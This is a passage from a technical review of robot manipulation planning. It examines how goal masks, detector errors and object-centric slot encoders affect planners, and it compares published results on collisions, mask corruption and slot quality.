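| π₀ | 47% | 33% | 37% |
| X-VLA | 40% | 28% | 35% |

Between a fifth and a third of the successes therefore involved a collision. In scenes without obstacles, only 3% of trials disturbed another object, so a benchmark with a clear table would have recorded few collisions. Most of the increase in collisions came with the first six obstacles, and adding more made little difference.

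These two studies measure how often a robot disturbs other things when its success criterion leaves them out. Their policies follow instructions and have no goal image, so the results don't show how a planner with a masked goal would compare.

The limits also vary. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) counts a violation when any bystander object moves more than 5 mm. For SimVLA, another instruction-following policy, the violation rate ranged from 4.5% to 15% across four groups of tasks. Nudging the bowl 5 cm would be a violation in SafeVLA-Bench and RoboPRO, but not under the 10 cm limit of Rasouli and colleagues. The overlap rule in room rearrangement allows a sideways shift of up to a third of the bowl's width, so a 20 cm bowl would pass and a 10 cm one would fail.

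Distance can't show whether the object was damaged. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives each object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when forces, temperatures or spilled liquids exceed what the object can withstand. A fragile vase loses health from a lighter knock than a metal pan does. The score detects when a vase cracks in place, but not when the robot gently slides it to the wrong end of the table. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also covers several kinds of hazard, and found that between 12.5% and 37.5% of successful trials were unsafe, depending on the policy.

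None of these limits distinguishes a necessary disturbance from a careless one. Rasouli and colleagues say that a robot in a crowded space may have to move things to reach its target, yet their score penalises any supporting object that ends up more than 10 cm away. RoboPRO's strictness is easier to justify because its demonstrations come from a motion planner that avoids collisions.

Those demonstrations could have taught the policies to be careful. Li and colleagues trained one version of π₀.₅ only on cluttered scenes and another only on clean scenes, then tested both on 12 tasks. In clutter, the clutter-trained version succeeded in 55.4% of trials and the clean-trained version in 23.8%. They succeeded without a collision in 38.3% and 15.8% of trials, respectively, so 31% of the clutter-trained version's successes involved a collision, compared with 34% of the other's. Training in clutter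 more than doubled the success rate but barely changed the share of successes that involved a collision.

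## What happens when the mask is wrong?

A mask limits the goal correctly only if it covers the right pixels. In most of the experiments so far, a simulator drew the masks from true positions or a person pointed at the object. A robot working on its own usually depends on a detector or a segmenter, which traces objects' outlines, and both make mistakes. Shahriar and colleagues left the study of their system's sensitivity to mask errors to later work, but other groups tested their own systems in 2025 and 2026 by deliberately corrupting masks.

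### Too small or too large

If a goal mask is too small, part of the requested change goes unchecked. For example, if the mask misses a mug's handle, the robot can put the mug in the right place with the handle pointing in any direction.

If the mask is too large, incidental differences affect the planner's choice again. Suppose the mug's mask also covers part of the robot's arm, which gives the arm's squared error a weight of w. Plan A puts the mug in place but leaves the arm 30 cm from its pose in the photo, so its total error is 900w. Plan B leaves the mug 10 cm short, so its total error is still 100. The planner chooses plan B again once w exceeds one ninth.

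The published tests corrupt target masks, not goal masks. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) describes a system that uses about five reference photos to find a person's own cup among similar ones. The system tints the cup in the camera image and changes "my cup" in the instruction to, for example, "the red cup". An existing policy then acts on the edited image and instruction without further training. The table shows success rates for two simulated robots as the tinted area shrinks or grows.

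| Mask size relative to the original | Google Robot | WidowX |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 62.7% | 83.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.0% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 60.8% |

Doubling the mask hurt slightly more than halving it, probably because the tint then spread to neighbouring objects.

Smaller mask errors can be almost harmless. *Anchoring Attention in Clutter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot hand that emptied a bin of similar objects one at a time. Trimming a thin border off each mask lowered average success from 67.5% to 65.2%, and cutting a quarter off its length lowered it to 66.2%. With standard errors of about two points, neither drop is clear. The paper didn't test enlarged or shifted masks, or run the finished policy without any mask, so it's hard to tell how much of this tolerance is because the policy relies little on the mask.

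In *MaskWAM*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also moved the mask. Their robot receives a mask only for the first frame and predicts how the marked region will move. In one task, it had to pick a particular item from 16 tightly packed cosmetics. Slightly trimming, enlarging or shifting the mask, or removing a small part of it, had little effect on success, but success fell clearly when the mask shifted a long way or lost most of its area.

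A mask that has lost most of its area may stop helping. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) compares a policy's predictions with and without the object in the image, to make the policy depend more on the object. This raised one policy's success at picking up a can from 25% to 40%, but only to 27% when the mask was missing 60% of its pixels.

### The wrong object

A mask on the wrong object gives the robot the wrong goal. If the goal mask covers the bowl instead of the mug, the robot can reduce the goal distance to zero by moving the bowl 5 cm, and the mistake can't be detected from the distance.

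Lee and colleagues observed this with target masks. Their system sometimes matched the reference photos to a lookalike and tinted that object throughout the attempt, and the robot steadily headed for it. With one camera, wrong masks accounted for 13% of the Google Robot's failures and 21% of the WidowX's, or about 5% and 4% of all attempts.

With three cameras, the system chose the object separately in each view, so one camera could mark the person's cup while another marked a lookalike. Such contradictions explained more than half of the failures, or about 23% of all attempts in simulation and 16% on a real robot. The robots and tasks also differed, so the extra cameras may not account for the whole increase.

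### Flickering masks and covered objects

A detector that processes each frame separately can mark the target mug in one frame, a similar mug in the next, and nothing in the one after. Lee and colleagues blame such switches for the poor results of methods that locate the object again at every step.

A brief gap in detection matters less because Shahriar and colleagues' policy receives the last three frames together, and one missed detection still leaves two masks. After a longer gap, the input looks the same as when the target is out of view. Their wheeled robot learned to turn on the spot when its mask was empty, and an arm that had learned a similar response would turn away from a mug in plain sight.

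The gripper causes the most predictable gap in the mask, because it covers the object just as the robot arrives. Suppose the mug's mask fills 36% of the view from 10 cm away, which gives a mask-size reward of 0.95. If the gripper hides half the mug, the mask shrinks to 18% and the reward drops to 0.72, as if the arm had backed off to 14 cm. The mask's centre also shifts. If the mug is 8 cm wide and the gripper hides its right half, the centre of what remains is 2 cm too far left. In *RoboTrack* (2026), where a robot moves liquid between vials with a pipette, this kind of shift spoiled the alignment. Tracking points on the vial's rim worked better, but failed when a sheet of paper hid the vial completely.

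Memory helps when the target is hidden for only a few seconds. Lee and colleagues hid the target from the Google Robot for four seconds, and the tracker found the right object again in 95.5% of attempts. After eight seconds, it did so in only 65.5%, and task success had fallen from 62.7% to 35.8%. *SAM2Grasp* (2025) reports 77% success with 40% of the video frames blacked out, while two other methods fell almost to zero. That test is easier than one in which the gripper covers the target, because random blackouts leave many clear frames in between.

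Memory matters even more when the mask supplies the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed ROLL's memory of earlier frames, the policy learned very poorly on a task where the arm often covers the puck.

### Shadows, reflections and things resting on the target

Even a perfect outline of a mug leaves out its shadow and its reflection in a polished table, both of which move with it. This is mostly harmless for a goal mask, since the shadow and reflection aren't part of the goal. A shadow inside the outline is worse because the mask keeps it as part of the goal, as when the arm shades the mug in the goal photo. A system that finds objects by subtracting a fixed background, as ROLL does, can also mistake a shadow for part of an object unless it filters shadows out. A detector may mistake the reflection for a second mug.

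Objects resting on the object to be moved are a bigger problem. Suppose the mug stands on a tray and the person wants the tray moved. If the mask covers only the tray, a plan that tips the mug onto the floor can score as well as one that carries it safely. The person has to include the mug too, with a target that moves with the tray.

### An arm that pursued false detections

When the mask also supplies the reward, a false detection can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Shahriar and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a real Franka arm from scratch to reach whichever of four stationary objects they chose: a red block, a baseball, an artificial pear or a pair of glasses. A detector's box around the target served as both the goal and the basis of the reward. Training lasted 100,000 steps, and each attempt ended after 100 steps, or earlier if the arm came within 13 cm of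 the target. They tried two detectors, Detic and Grounding DINO, with the same learning method.

With Detic, the arm learned to reach the objects within 60,000 steps. It made 3,328 attempts over the whole run, averaging about 30 steps each. Afterwards, it could follow a plastic banana that it had never trained on as someone pushed the banana around the table with a stick.

The arm failed when Grounding DINO supplied the masks. It made 1,000 attempts, which would fill the entire run at 100 steps each, so apparently no attempt ended early and the arm never got within 13 cm of a target. Shahriar and colleagues report that the detector often marked things other than the target, and that the arm tried to exploit the reward from these false masks.

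Their mask-size reward shows why this pays.

| What the mask covers | Marked fraction of the view | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The real target, seen from far away | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Something else, by mistake | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The reward depends only on the size of the mask. An arm that points its camera at whatever triggers the false box therefore earns nine times as much as one that has correctly found a distant pear.

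Staying at the false box can even score higher than a successful reach. In simulation, the agent also lost 1 point per step and gained 5 on arrival. If the real arm used the same numbers, staying at the false box for 100 steps would total about −9.5. A reach that took 30 steps, with an average mask reward of 0.3, would total 30 × (0.3 − 1) + 5 = −16. A practised arm that took only 10 steps would do better, at −2, but an arm that has settled on the false box may never learn this.

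The result seems to rest on one run per detector, so it doesn't show which detector is better in general. Grounding DINO worked well for the group's UR10e arm, which had already learned in simulation with true masks.

### False rewards and missing rewards

A missed detection gives the wrong reward, but it does less harm than a false one. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a simulated arm to reach a point and randomly flipped some of its rewards. The arm still learned when a large share of its successes went unrewarded, because the remaining rewards still pointed to the goal. Performance dropped sharply when failures sometimes earned a reward, because a false reward encourages the agent to return to a state that doesn't achieve the task.

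*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Agents learned more slowly when their reward for following instructions contained false positives than when they had no such reward.

But removing the detector from the reward is not enough. In the earlier grasping study from Shahriar's group, Wang and colleagues based the reward on the true distance to the object, so a false mask brought no reward. They trained one policy with masks from Grounding DINO and another with true masks, then tested both using the detector's masks. The figures are from each policy's best training run, and touching the object with one side of the gripper counted as success.

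| Masks during training | Training objects | New object alone | With one other object | With two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the detector | 21% | 28% | 22% | 24% |
| True | 90% | 82% | 79% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor training result to false positives, which directed the arm to the wrong objects. If the mask often marks one object while the reward rises for approaching another, training does little to teach the policy to follow the mask. The second row also shows that the detector makes more mistakes with more objects on the table.

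The detector was good enough for 90% success yet ruined training, probably in part because its accuracy depends on the view. Wang and colleagues note that it does worse when the object is partly out of frame or at an awkward angle or distance. An untrained arm moves at random and produces many such views, while a trained one keeps the object in sight.

Errors at the edges of a mask seem to matter much less in training. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes a system that uses masks to learn about actions from videos with distracting backgrounds. The system still beat three other methods when its training masks were shrunk or grown by up to three pixels, which cut their overlap with the true masks to between 40% and 60%.

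### Boxes or exact outlines?

Shahriar and colleagues mark objects with boxes. They also tried exact outlines, which made performance slightly worse. They suspect that outlines generalise less well from one object to another, because a box hides most of an object's shape, but they say this needs more investigation.

Lee and colleagues found a large difference in the other direction. Tinting the object's exact outline gave 62.7% success on the Google Robot and 83.5% on the WidowX, while tinting a box gave 33.9% and 47.2%. The two results are compatible because Shahriar's policy trained with boxes and only had to come within 10 cm of the object. Lee's policy had never trained with tints and had to grasp one object among lookalikes, where a tinted box can colour part of a neighbouring object.

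Boxes also cause errors when their size sets the reward, because that size changes with the object's angle in the image. Seen from above, a spoon 20 cm long and 2 cm wide has a box that covers 40 cm² of table when the spoon is parallel to an edge of the image. If the robot turns its camera by 45 degrees, the box becomes a square of about 242 cm². A box that filled 2% of the view now fills 12%, and the reward rises from 0.10 to 0.54, although the camera is no closer. The area inside an exact outline would stay the same.

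Neither kind of mask shows where to take hold. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that a box draws the arm to the middle of a cup, even if someone wants the robot to grip the handle. They point out that the policy also receives the full camera image, from which it could learn to find the handle. Yu and colleagues' system accepts a mask covering just the part to touch. Without such a mask, the robot can grasp the wrong place even when the outline is good. 36% of Zhang and colleagues' failed grasps happened because the hand closed on the seam between two touching objects.

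### Making masks more reliable

The simplest protection against flicker is to choose the object once and then track it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) tested the tracker SAM2 on videos of robots, starting from a correct box. SAM2 followed 98.3% of objects without interruption, permanently lost 1.0% and confused 0.6% with a neighbour. But if the tracker starts on the wrong mug, it will keep following that mug. *HINT* (2026) reruns the detector with the same description whenever the tracker's confidence falls below 0.5. This repairs a mask that has drifted, but if the description fits two mugs, the detector could still select the wrong one.

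Confidence thresholds can also filter the detector's output. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.55 to balance false detections against missed ones. False rewards do more harm than missed ones, so a stricter threshold makes sense when the output feeds the reward. *VLAW* (2026) uses a strict threshold with a vision model that classifies a robot's attempts as successes or failures. It counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which sharply reduced false positives in 40 attempts that people had checked.

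A confidence threshold won't filter out a detector's confident mistakes, so it helps to check the mask against other facts. Zhang and colleagues reject candidates that lie outside the bin or have an implausible size. A similar size limit would rule out a box covering 30% of the view when the camera is too far away for the target to look that big.

A person can settle cases that the detector can't. To prepare training recordings, Zhang and colleagues clicked on the target and, where necessary, on neighbours that the mask should exclude. Yu and colleagues had people check every recording's masks; 91% needed no correction, and checking fifty recordings took about three minutes. Nobody could check every frame of a 100,000-step training run, but a robot could ask for one click before it starts.

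For trial-and-error learning, the group's results favour training with true masks in simulation and adding the detector afterwards. An arm that learns entirely in the real world can't be trained this way. For such a robot, Lin and colleagues offer a reward that needs no detector. The reward is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image, and the robot gets enough matches to learn from by treating images from its own attempts as goals. Requiring an exact match rules out false positives, but the whole image has to match, including the arm and the bowl.

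## What happens when the slots are wrong?

An object-centric encoder divides the scene into slots without a detector, but it can divide the scene badly. It is trained to reconstruct or predict what the camera shows, and it can sometimes do that well with slots that match no single object. This may barely affect a planner that compares every slot with the goal. It matters more when a person wants to set a goal for the mug alone, because the goal then applies to whatever the mug's slot contains.

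### Setting a goal on a faulty slot

Suppose the mug and the bowl share a slot. The person can include both in the goal or neither, but can't ask for the mug alone. The slot may also fail to record the two objects separately. If it recorded only their average position, moving the mug 40 cm and the bowl 5 cm in the same direction would look the same as moving only the bowl 45 cm that way.

The mug, bowl, arm, vase and background need five slots, so an encoder with only four has to combine at least two of them. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna et al., 2026) used three slots for a simulated robot arm and a cube, and the arm ended up in the same slot as its shadow. This is harmless if the goal leaves out the arm, because the shadow is left out too. But if the goal includes the arm's pose, it also includes the shadow, so matching it requires the same lighting as the target image.

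Extra slots can cause the opposite error by splitting one object. In the block-pushing model that Donninelli and Panizon examined, one slot covered the T-shaped block and another covered only part of it. The block's angle was easier to recover from the first slot (correlation 0.934) than from the second (0.677). A goal set on the second slot would roughly specify the block's position but only loosely constrain its angle. If the goal includes both slots, the block counts about twice in the total.

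A slot can also mix an object with its background. A goal set on such a slot includes the mug, part of the table and the light on it, so some incidental differences between the current image and the goal image count again. If the slot covers a fixed region, it works like an outline drawn on the goal photo, and it describes bare table once the mug leaves that region.

A small object, such as a mug, may be included in the background's slot instead of getting its own. The person specifying the goal then can't select the mug separately, and leaving the background out of the goal leaves out the mug too.

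What each slot holds can change when a model is retrained, so checking one trained model isn't enough to know what the slots in the next will hold. Donninelli and Panizon trained their cube model three times. Each version had a slot that picked out the cube, but the three versions divided the arm, gripper and background among their slots differently.

### Slots that change object

Even a slot that starts on the right object may not stay there. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in video. In the encoders it examines, each slot starts with its value from the previous frame and then competes for parts of the new one. In the paper's example, a capsized kayak hides a kayaker. The kayaker's slot has to take some visible part of the image, so it takes the hull and gradually loses its description of the person. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents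 them.

A robot's arm could hide a mug in the same way. A goal set on the mug's slot would then require the arm to go where the mug should be. The same thing happened to Finn and Levine's robot when its designated pixel ended up on the arm.

The remedy in *TSA* is to let a slot wait. The encoder learns an activation score α between 0 and 1 for each slot in each frame, and updates the slot with

new value = α × (value suggested by the present frame) + (1 − α) × (old value)

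While the object is hidden, α should be close to 0. Even a score of 0.1 would be too high for a long gap, because only about 35% of the original description would remain after ten frames. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add training terms that discourage unnecessary activity and push the scores toward 0 or 1. A low score also reduces the slot's contribution to the rebuilt image, so training puts less pressure on a waiting slot to describe something else.

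On a set of long real videos in which objects often disappear, the new method raised IDF1, which measures how well each object's identity is kept, to 36.9 out of 100. None of the five earlier versions tested scored above 4.3. In a separate breakdown, the new method scored 38.9 for objects that never disappeared and 22.0 for those hidden for more than 20 frames, so it still makes many errors when objects are hidden for a long time.

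### Two mugs that trade places

Slots can be accurate in both images and still lead to the wrong comparison. Suppose a red mug and a blue mug stand 10 cm apart, and the goal image shows them in each other's places. Each slot records a position in centimetres and a colour, and the two colours differ by 3 units. The squared distances are:

| | Red mug in the goal image | Blue mug in the goal image |
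|---|---|---|
| Red mug now | 10² = 100 | 3² = 9 |
| Blue mug now | 3² = 9 | 10² = 100 |

Comparing each mug with its own goal gives a total distance of 200. Comparing each mug with the other mug's goal gives 18, because the positions then match exactly and only the colours differ. Spieler et al. and Nam et al. both use the pairing with the smallest total distance, so their planners would compute 18, which makes the task look nearly done before either mug has moved.

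The finished swap would still have a cost of 0, so a planner that can foresee the entire swap could find it. But if both mugs move at the same rate and slip past each other, the cost rises from 18 to about 59 when each has gone 4.5 cm, and drops below 18 only after each has gone 7 cm. A planner that can foresee only the first 5 cm gets the lowest cost by leaving the mugs alone. Slot-MPC, which adjusts a proposed plan in small steps that reduce the cost, would also tend to keep them still unless the proposal already carried them past the middle of the swap.

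Setting a goal for the red mug alone doesn't help if the planner still searches for the slot closest to that goal. The red mug is at a distance of 100 from the goal and the blue mug is at a distance of only 9, so the planner would accept the blue mug as a near match.

The outcome depends on how strongly the encoder represents colour compared with position. With these numbers, the crossed pairing is the closer match whenever the colours differ by less than 10 units. If the mugs are identical, its mismatch is 0, which is correct judging by the photo alone, because the photo can't show which mug is which.

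### Keeping the slots in order

A planner that always compares slot 1 with slot 1 avoids the mistake if slot 1 holds the red mug in both images. The cost then starts at 200 and falls as the mugs approach their goals. Donninelli and Panizon compare slots this way. So do Nazirjonov and colleagues, who replaced Nam and colleagues' encoder with one trained to keep each object in the same slot over time.

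If the order of the slots changes, nothing corrects it. If slot 1 takes whichever mug is on the left, the planner compares the red mug with the blue one and computes 18 again. If the slots swap objects after the robot has finished, the completed scene scores 218 instead of 0, and the planner may undo the robot's work.

An encoder can outline objects correctly without keeping them in the same slots. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) shows videos in which an encoder that treats each frame separately outlines the objects correctly every time, but which slot holds which object changes at random. Carrying the slots over from the previous frame helps keep the order stable, and in one test copying them unchanged worked as well as a learned prediction of how they would change. A goal image has no previous frame, so its slots need some other link to those of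 the present scene, such as shared starting values.

Wen and colleagues provide that link with a shared bank of slots. Their planner compares where the red mug's slot appears now with where it appears in the goal image, so it can't match the red mug to the blue one as long as each has its own slot. They acknowledge that a slot may merge several objects or split one. If both mugs share a slot, its mask covers the same two places before and after the swap. The planner's cost is then 0 from the start, even though the mugs still need to be swapped.

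### Measuring how well slots separate objects

Researchers usually judge slots by comparing their masks with the objects' true outlines. Two metrics are common.

The foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI, measures whether the slots group pixels as the true objects do. It considers pairs of pixels that lie on objects, and counts how often the slots and the true outlines agree on whether the two belong together. It then corrects for chance:

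FG-ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (perfect agreement − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect grouping scores 1, or 100 on a percentage scale, and random grouping scores about 0.

Mean best overlap (mBO) measures how closely the slot masks fit the true objects. For each object, it takes the slot mask that overlaps it best and divides the area they share by the area they cover together. It then averages the results over all objects.

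FG-ARI and overlap respond to different errors. Suppose a mug covers 100 pixels, and its slot covers all of them plus 100 pixels of table. FG-ARI ignores the table pixels, so they don't lower it, but the slot's overlap with the mug is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. If two slots each cover half of the mug and nothing else, the best overlap is again 0.5, but FG-ARI also falls. A high FG-ARI therefore doesn't rule out a slot that mixes the mug with the background.

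Both metrics have video versions that score an entire clip, which penalises a slot for changing objects partway through. Even these scores can be high when object identities are tracked poorly. On crowded simulated videos, Nguyen and colleagues report that an earlier encoder, SlotContrast, had an FG-ARI of 70.6 but an IDF1 of 10.7. Loose masks may explain part of the gap, since SlotContrast's mBO was only 20.7, but judged by FG-ARI alone, its slots would have looked like a much better basis for choosing objects.

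### Better slots help up to a point

Until recently, nobody had tested whether slots that score well on these metrics also lead to better plans. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved versions of SlotContrast at several stages of training, with slots that ranged from poorly to well separated. They trained a world model on each version, using the same model design and planner each time, and measured success at pushing a T-shaped block. The planner received only images.

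The planner's success rate rose with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 when quality was measured by FG-ARI and 0.94 when measured by mBO. The gains levelled off once the slots were well separated. The planner succeeded in 84.7% of trials with the finished encoder and 74.7% with VideoSAUR, the encoder that Nam and colleagues had used. VideoSAUR split objects across slots and mixed them with the background.

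The correlation is strong evidence that something in the encoder's training matters for planning, but better separation of objects into slots may not be the only cause. An encoder late in its training probably also records positions more precisely, which would help a planner even if objects shared slots. The ten-point gap between the finished encoders may also reflect a difference in how the planner matched slots, by number for SlotContrast and by resemblance for VideoSAUR.

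In a second task, in which a simulated arm moves a cube, success levelled off much earlier. Random actions succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 2% in the block task, which left less room for better slots to help. Nazirjonov and colleagues also point out that the large arm is easy to outline and dominates the quality scores, while the small cube contributes little. This explanation fits FG-ARI, which counts pixels, better than mBO, which normally gives each object equal weight. With either score, the average can be high even when the slot for the cube, the one object that has to move, is poor.

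### When the planner compares masks

An object's size can affect the plan as well as the quality score. Spieler and colleagues tested this in Slot-MPC by changing only the measure of distance to the goal. Their usual measure compares the slot vectors, and the other sums the squared pixel differences between the slots' masks.

The table gives success rates over 50 episodes. The last row is the copied policy acting without planning.

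| Goal distance | Button | Lever | Stacking | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between slot vectors | 64% | 52% | 44% | 22% |
| Squared distance between slot vectors | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Squared distance between masks | 58% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| No planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |

Comparing masks did worst on all four tasks, even slightly worse than not planning. The differences from the last row are only one to four episodes per task, so they could be chance, but there is no sign that planning by comparing masks helped.

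Spieler and colleagues explain that the mask cost favours accurate predictions of the background and large objects. If an arm's mask changes in five times as many patches as the mug's, the arm counts five times as much, even if it has less far to go. The background's mask changes too, because it gains every patch an object uncovers and loses every patch an object newly covers.

Dividing the overlap of two masks by their combined area can reduce this bias. Spieler and colleagues still prefer to compare the slot vectors, because their world model learns to predict them.

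### Changed colours, backgrounds and shapes

An encoder that separates objects well in its training images may fail when the scene looks different. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested this by changing one thing at a time after training. In the block task, they changed the colours of the pusher, block, target marker and background, added a distracting object, and altered sizes and shapes. In the cube task, they changed the cube's colour and size, the arm's colour, the floor and the lighting, and shifted the camera's angle by 5 degrees.

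The comparison covered three planners. One used SlotContrast's slots, DINO-WM used a grid of image patches, and LeWM used a single vector for the whole scene. LeWM learned its encoder from the task's own images.

- **Object colours:** In the block task, the slot planner kept the highest success rates, DINO-WM lost a moderate amount, and LeWM collapsed.
- **Backgrounds:** A new background colour in the block task caused trouble for all three, and most for LeWM. In the cube task, the slot planner and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change, while a new background colour or camera angle brought LeWM close to the 48% that random actions achieve.
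- **Shapes:** Every planner failed when the shapes in the block task changed.

Slots probably explain only part of this robustness. The slot planner and DINO-WM both use frozen features that a large network learned from many other images. Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that these pretrained features appear to be the main reason both cope with new appearances. They didn't test slots learned only from the task's images, which would have shown how much the division into objects adds.

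Pretrained features can't solve the shape problem because a new shape also moves differently when pushed. An encoder may represent an L-shaped block perfectly in its slot while the world model predicts that the block will turn like a T. In a separate test, however, Wen and colleagues' planner still succeeded in 58% of trials with unfamiliar shapes, compared with 28% for DINO-WM and 30% for LeWM. Its success rate with the T-shaped block was 92%. The planner's world model draws on stored examples of how things have moved in the current scene, which may help it adjust to the new shape. Success with unfamiliar shapes fell to 40% when a more conventional predictor replaced this model.

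### Poor slots that still plan well

Nam and colleagues reported 88.67% success on the block task using VideoSAUR's poorly separated slots, which is hard to explain if planning depends on separating objects. Their system also had help from training the world model to fill in some hidden slots, and from the robot's own position, which they supplied to the system and added to the planning cost.

Nazirjonov and colleagues tried these aids separately and together. The table shows success rates on the block task, averaged over three runs.

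| Encoder | Robot's position supplied | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

With poor slots, supplying the position alone made no clear difference, and hiding a slot alone cut success by more than 20 points. Doing both raised success to 85.3%, level with good slots, which needed neither aid.

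Nam and colleagues credited hiding slots with teaching the model how objects affect each other. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model instead takes a shortcut, filling in the hidden slots from the robot's exact position. In their results, hiding slots helped only when that position was available, which fits this explanation but doesn't directly show what the model learned.

The robot's position also directly affects success in this task, because the success criterion combines the pusher's position error with the block's. Someone who only wants a mug moved would gain much less from knowing the robot's position, and adding it to the cost would pull the arm toward a pose nobody requested.

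A high success rate doesn't show that the encoder separated the objects. In Nam and colleagues' test, DINO-WM, which uses patches instead of object slots, did slightly better than their slot-based model. As long as the goal covers the whole scene, a planner can work with slots that mix the objects together.

To see why, let m be the mug's distance from its place in the photo and a the arm's. Suppose the encoder produces two slots that each contain a mixture of both, so that their errors are (m + a)/√2 and (m − a)/√2. The total cost is

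(m + a)²/2 + (m − a)²/2 = m² + a²

This is the same as the cost with one clean slot for each object, so a test of the full cost can't distinguish the two encoders. The difference appears when someone tries to leave the arm out. With clean slots, keeping only the mug's slot makes the planner choose plan A, as a goal mask does. With mixed slots, whichever slot is kept, plan A has a cost of 450 because it leaves the arm 30 cm off, and plan B has a cost of 50 because it leaves the mug 10 cm short, so the planner still chooses plan B.
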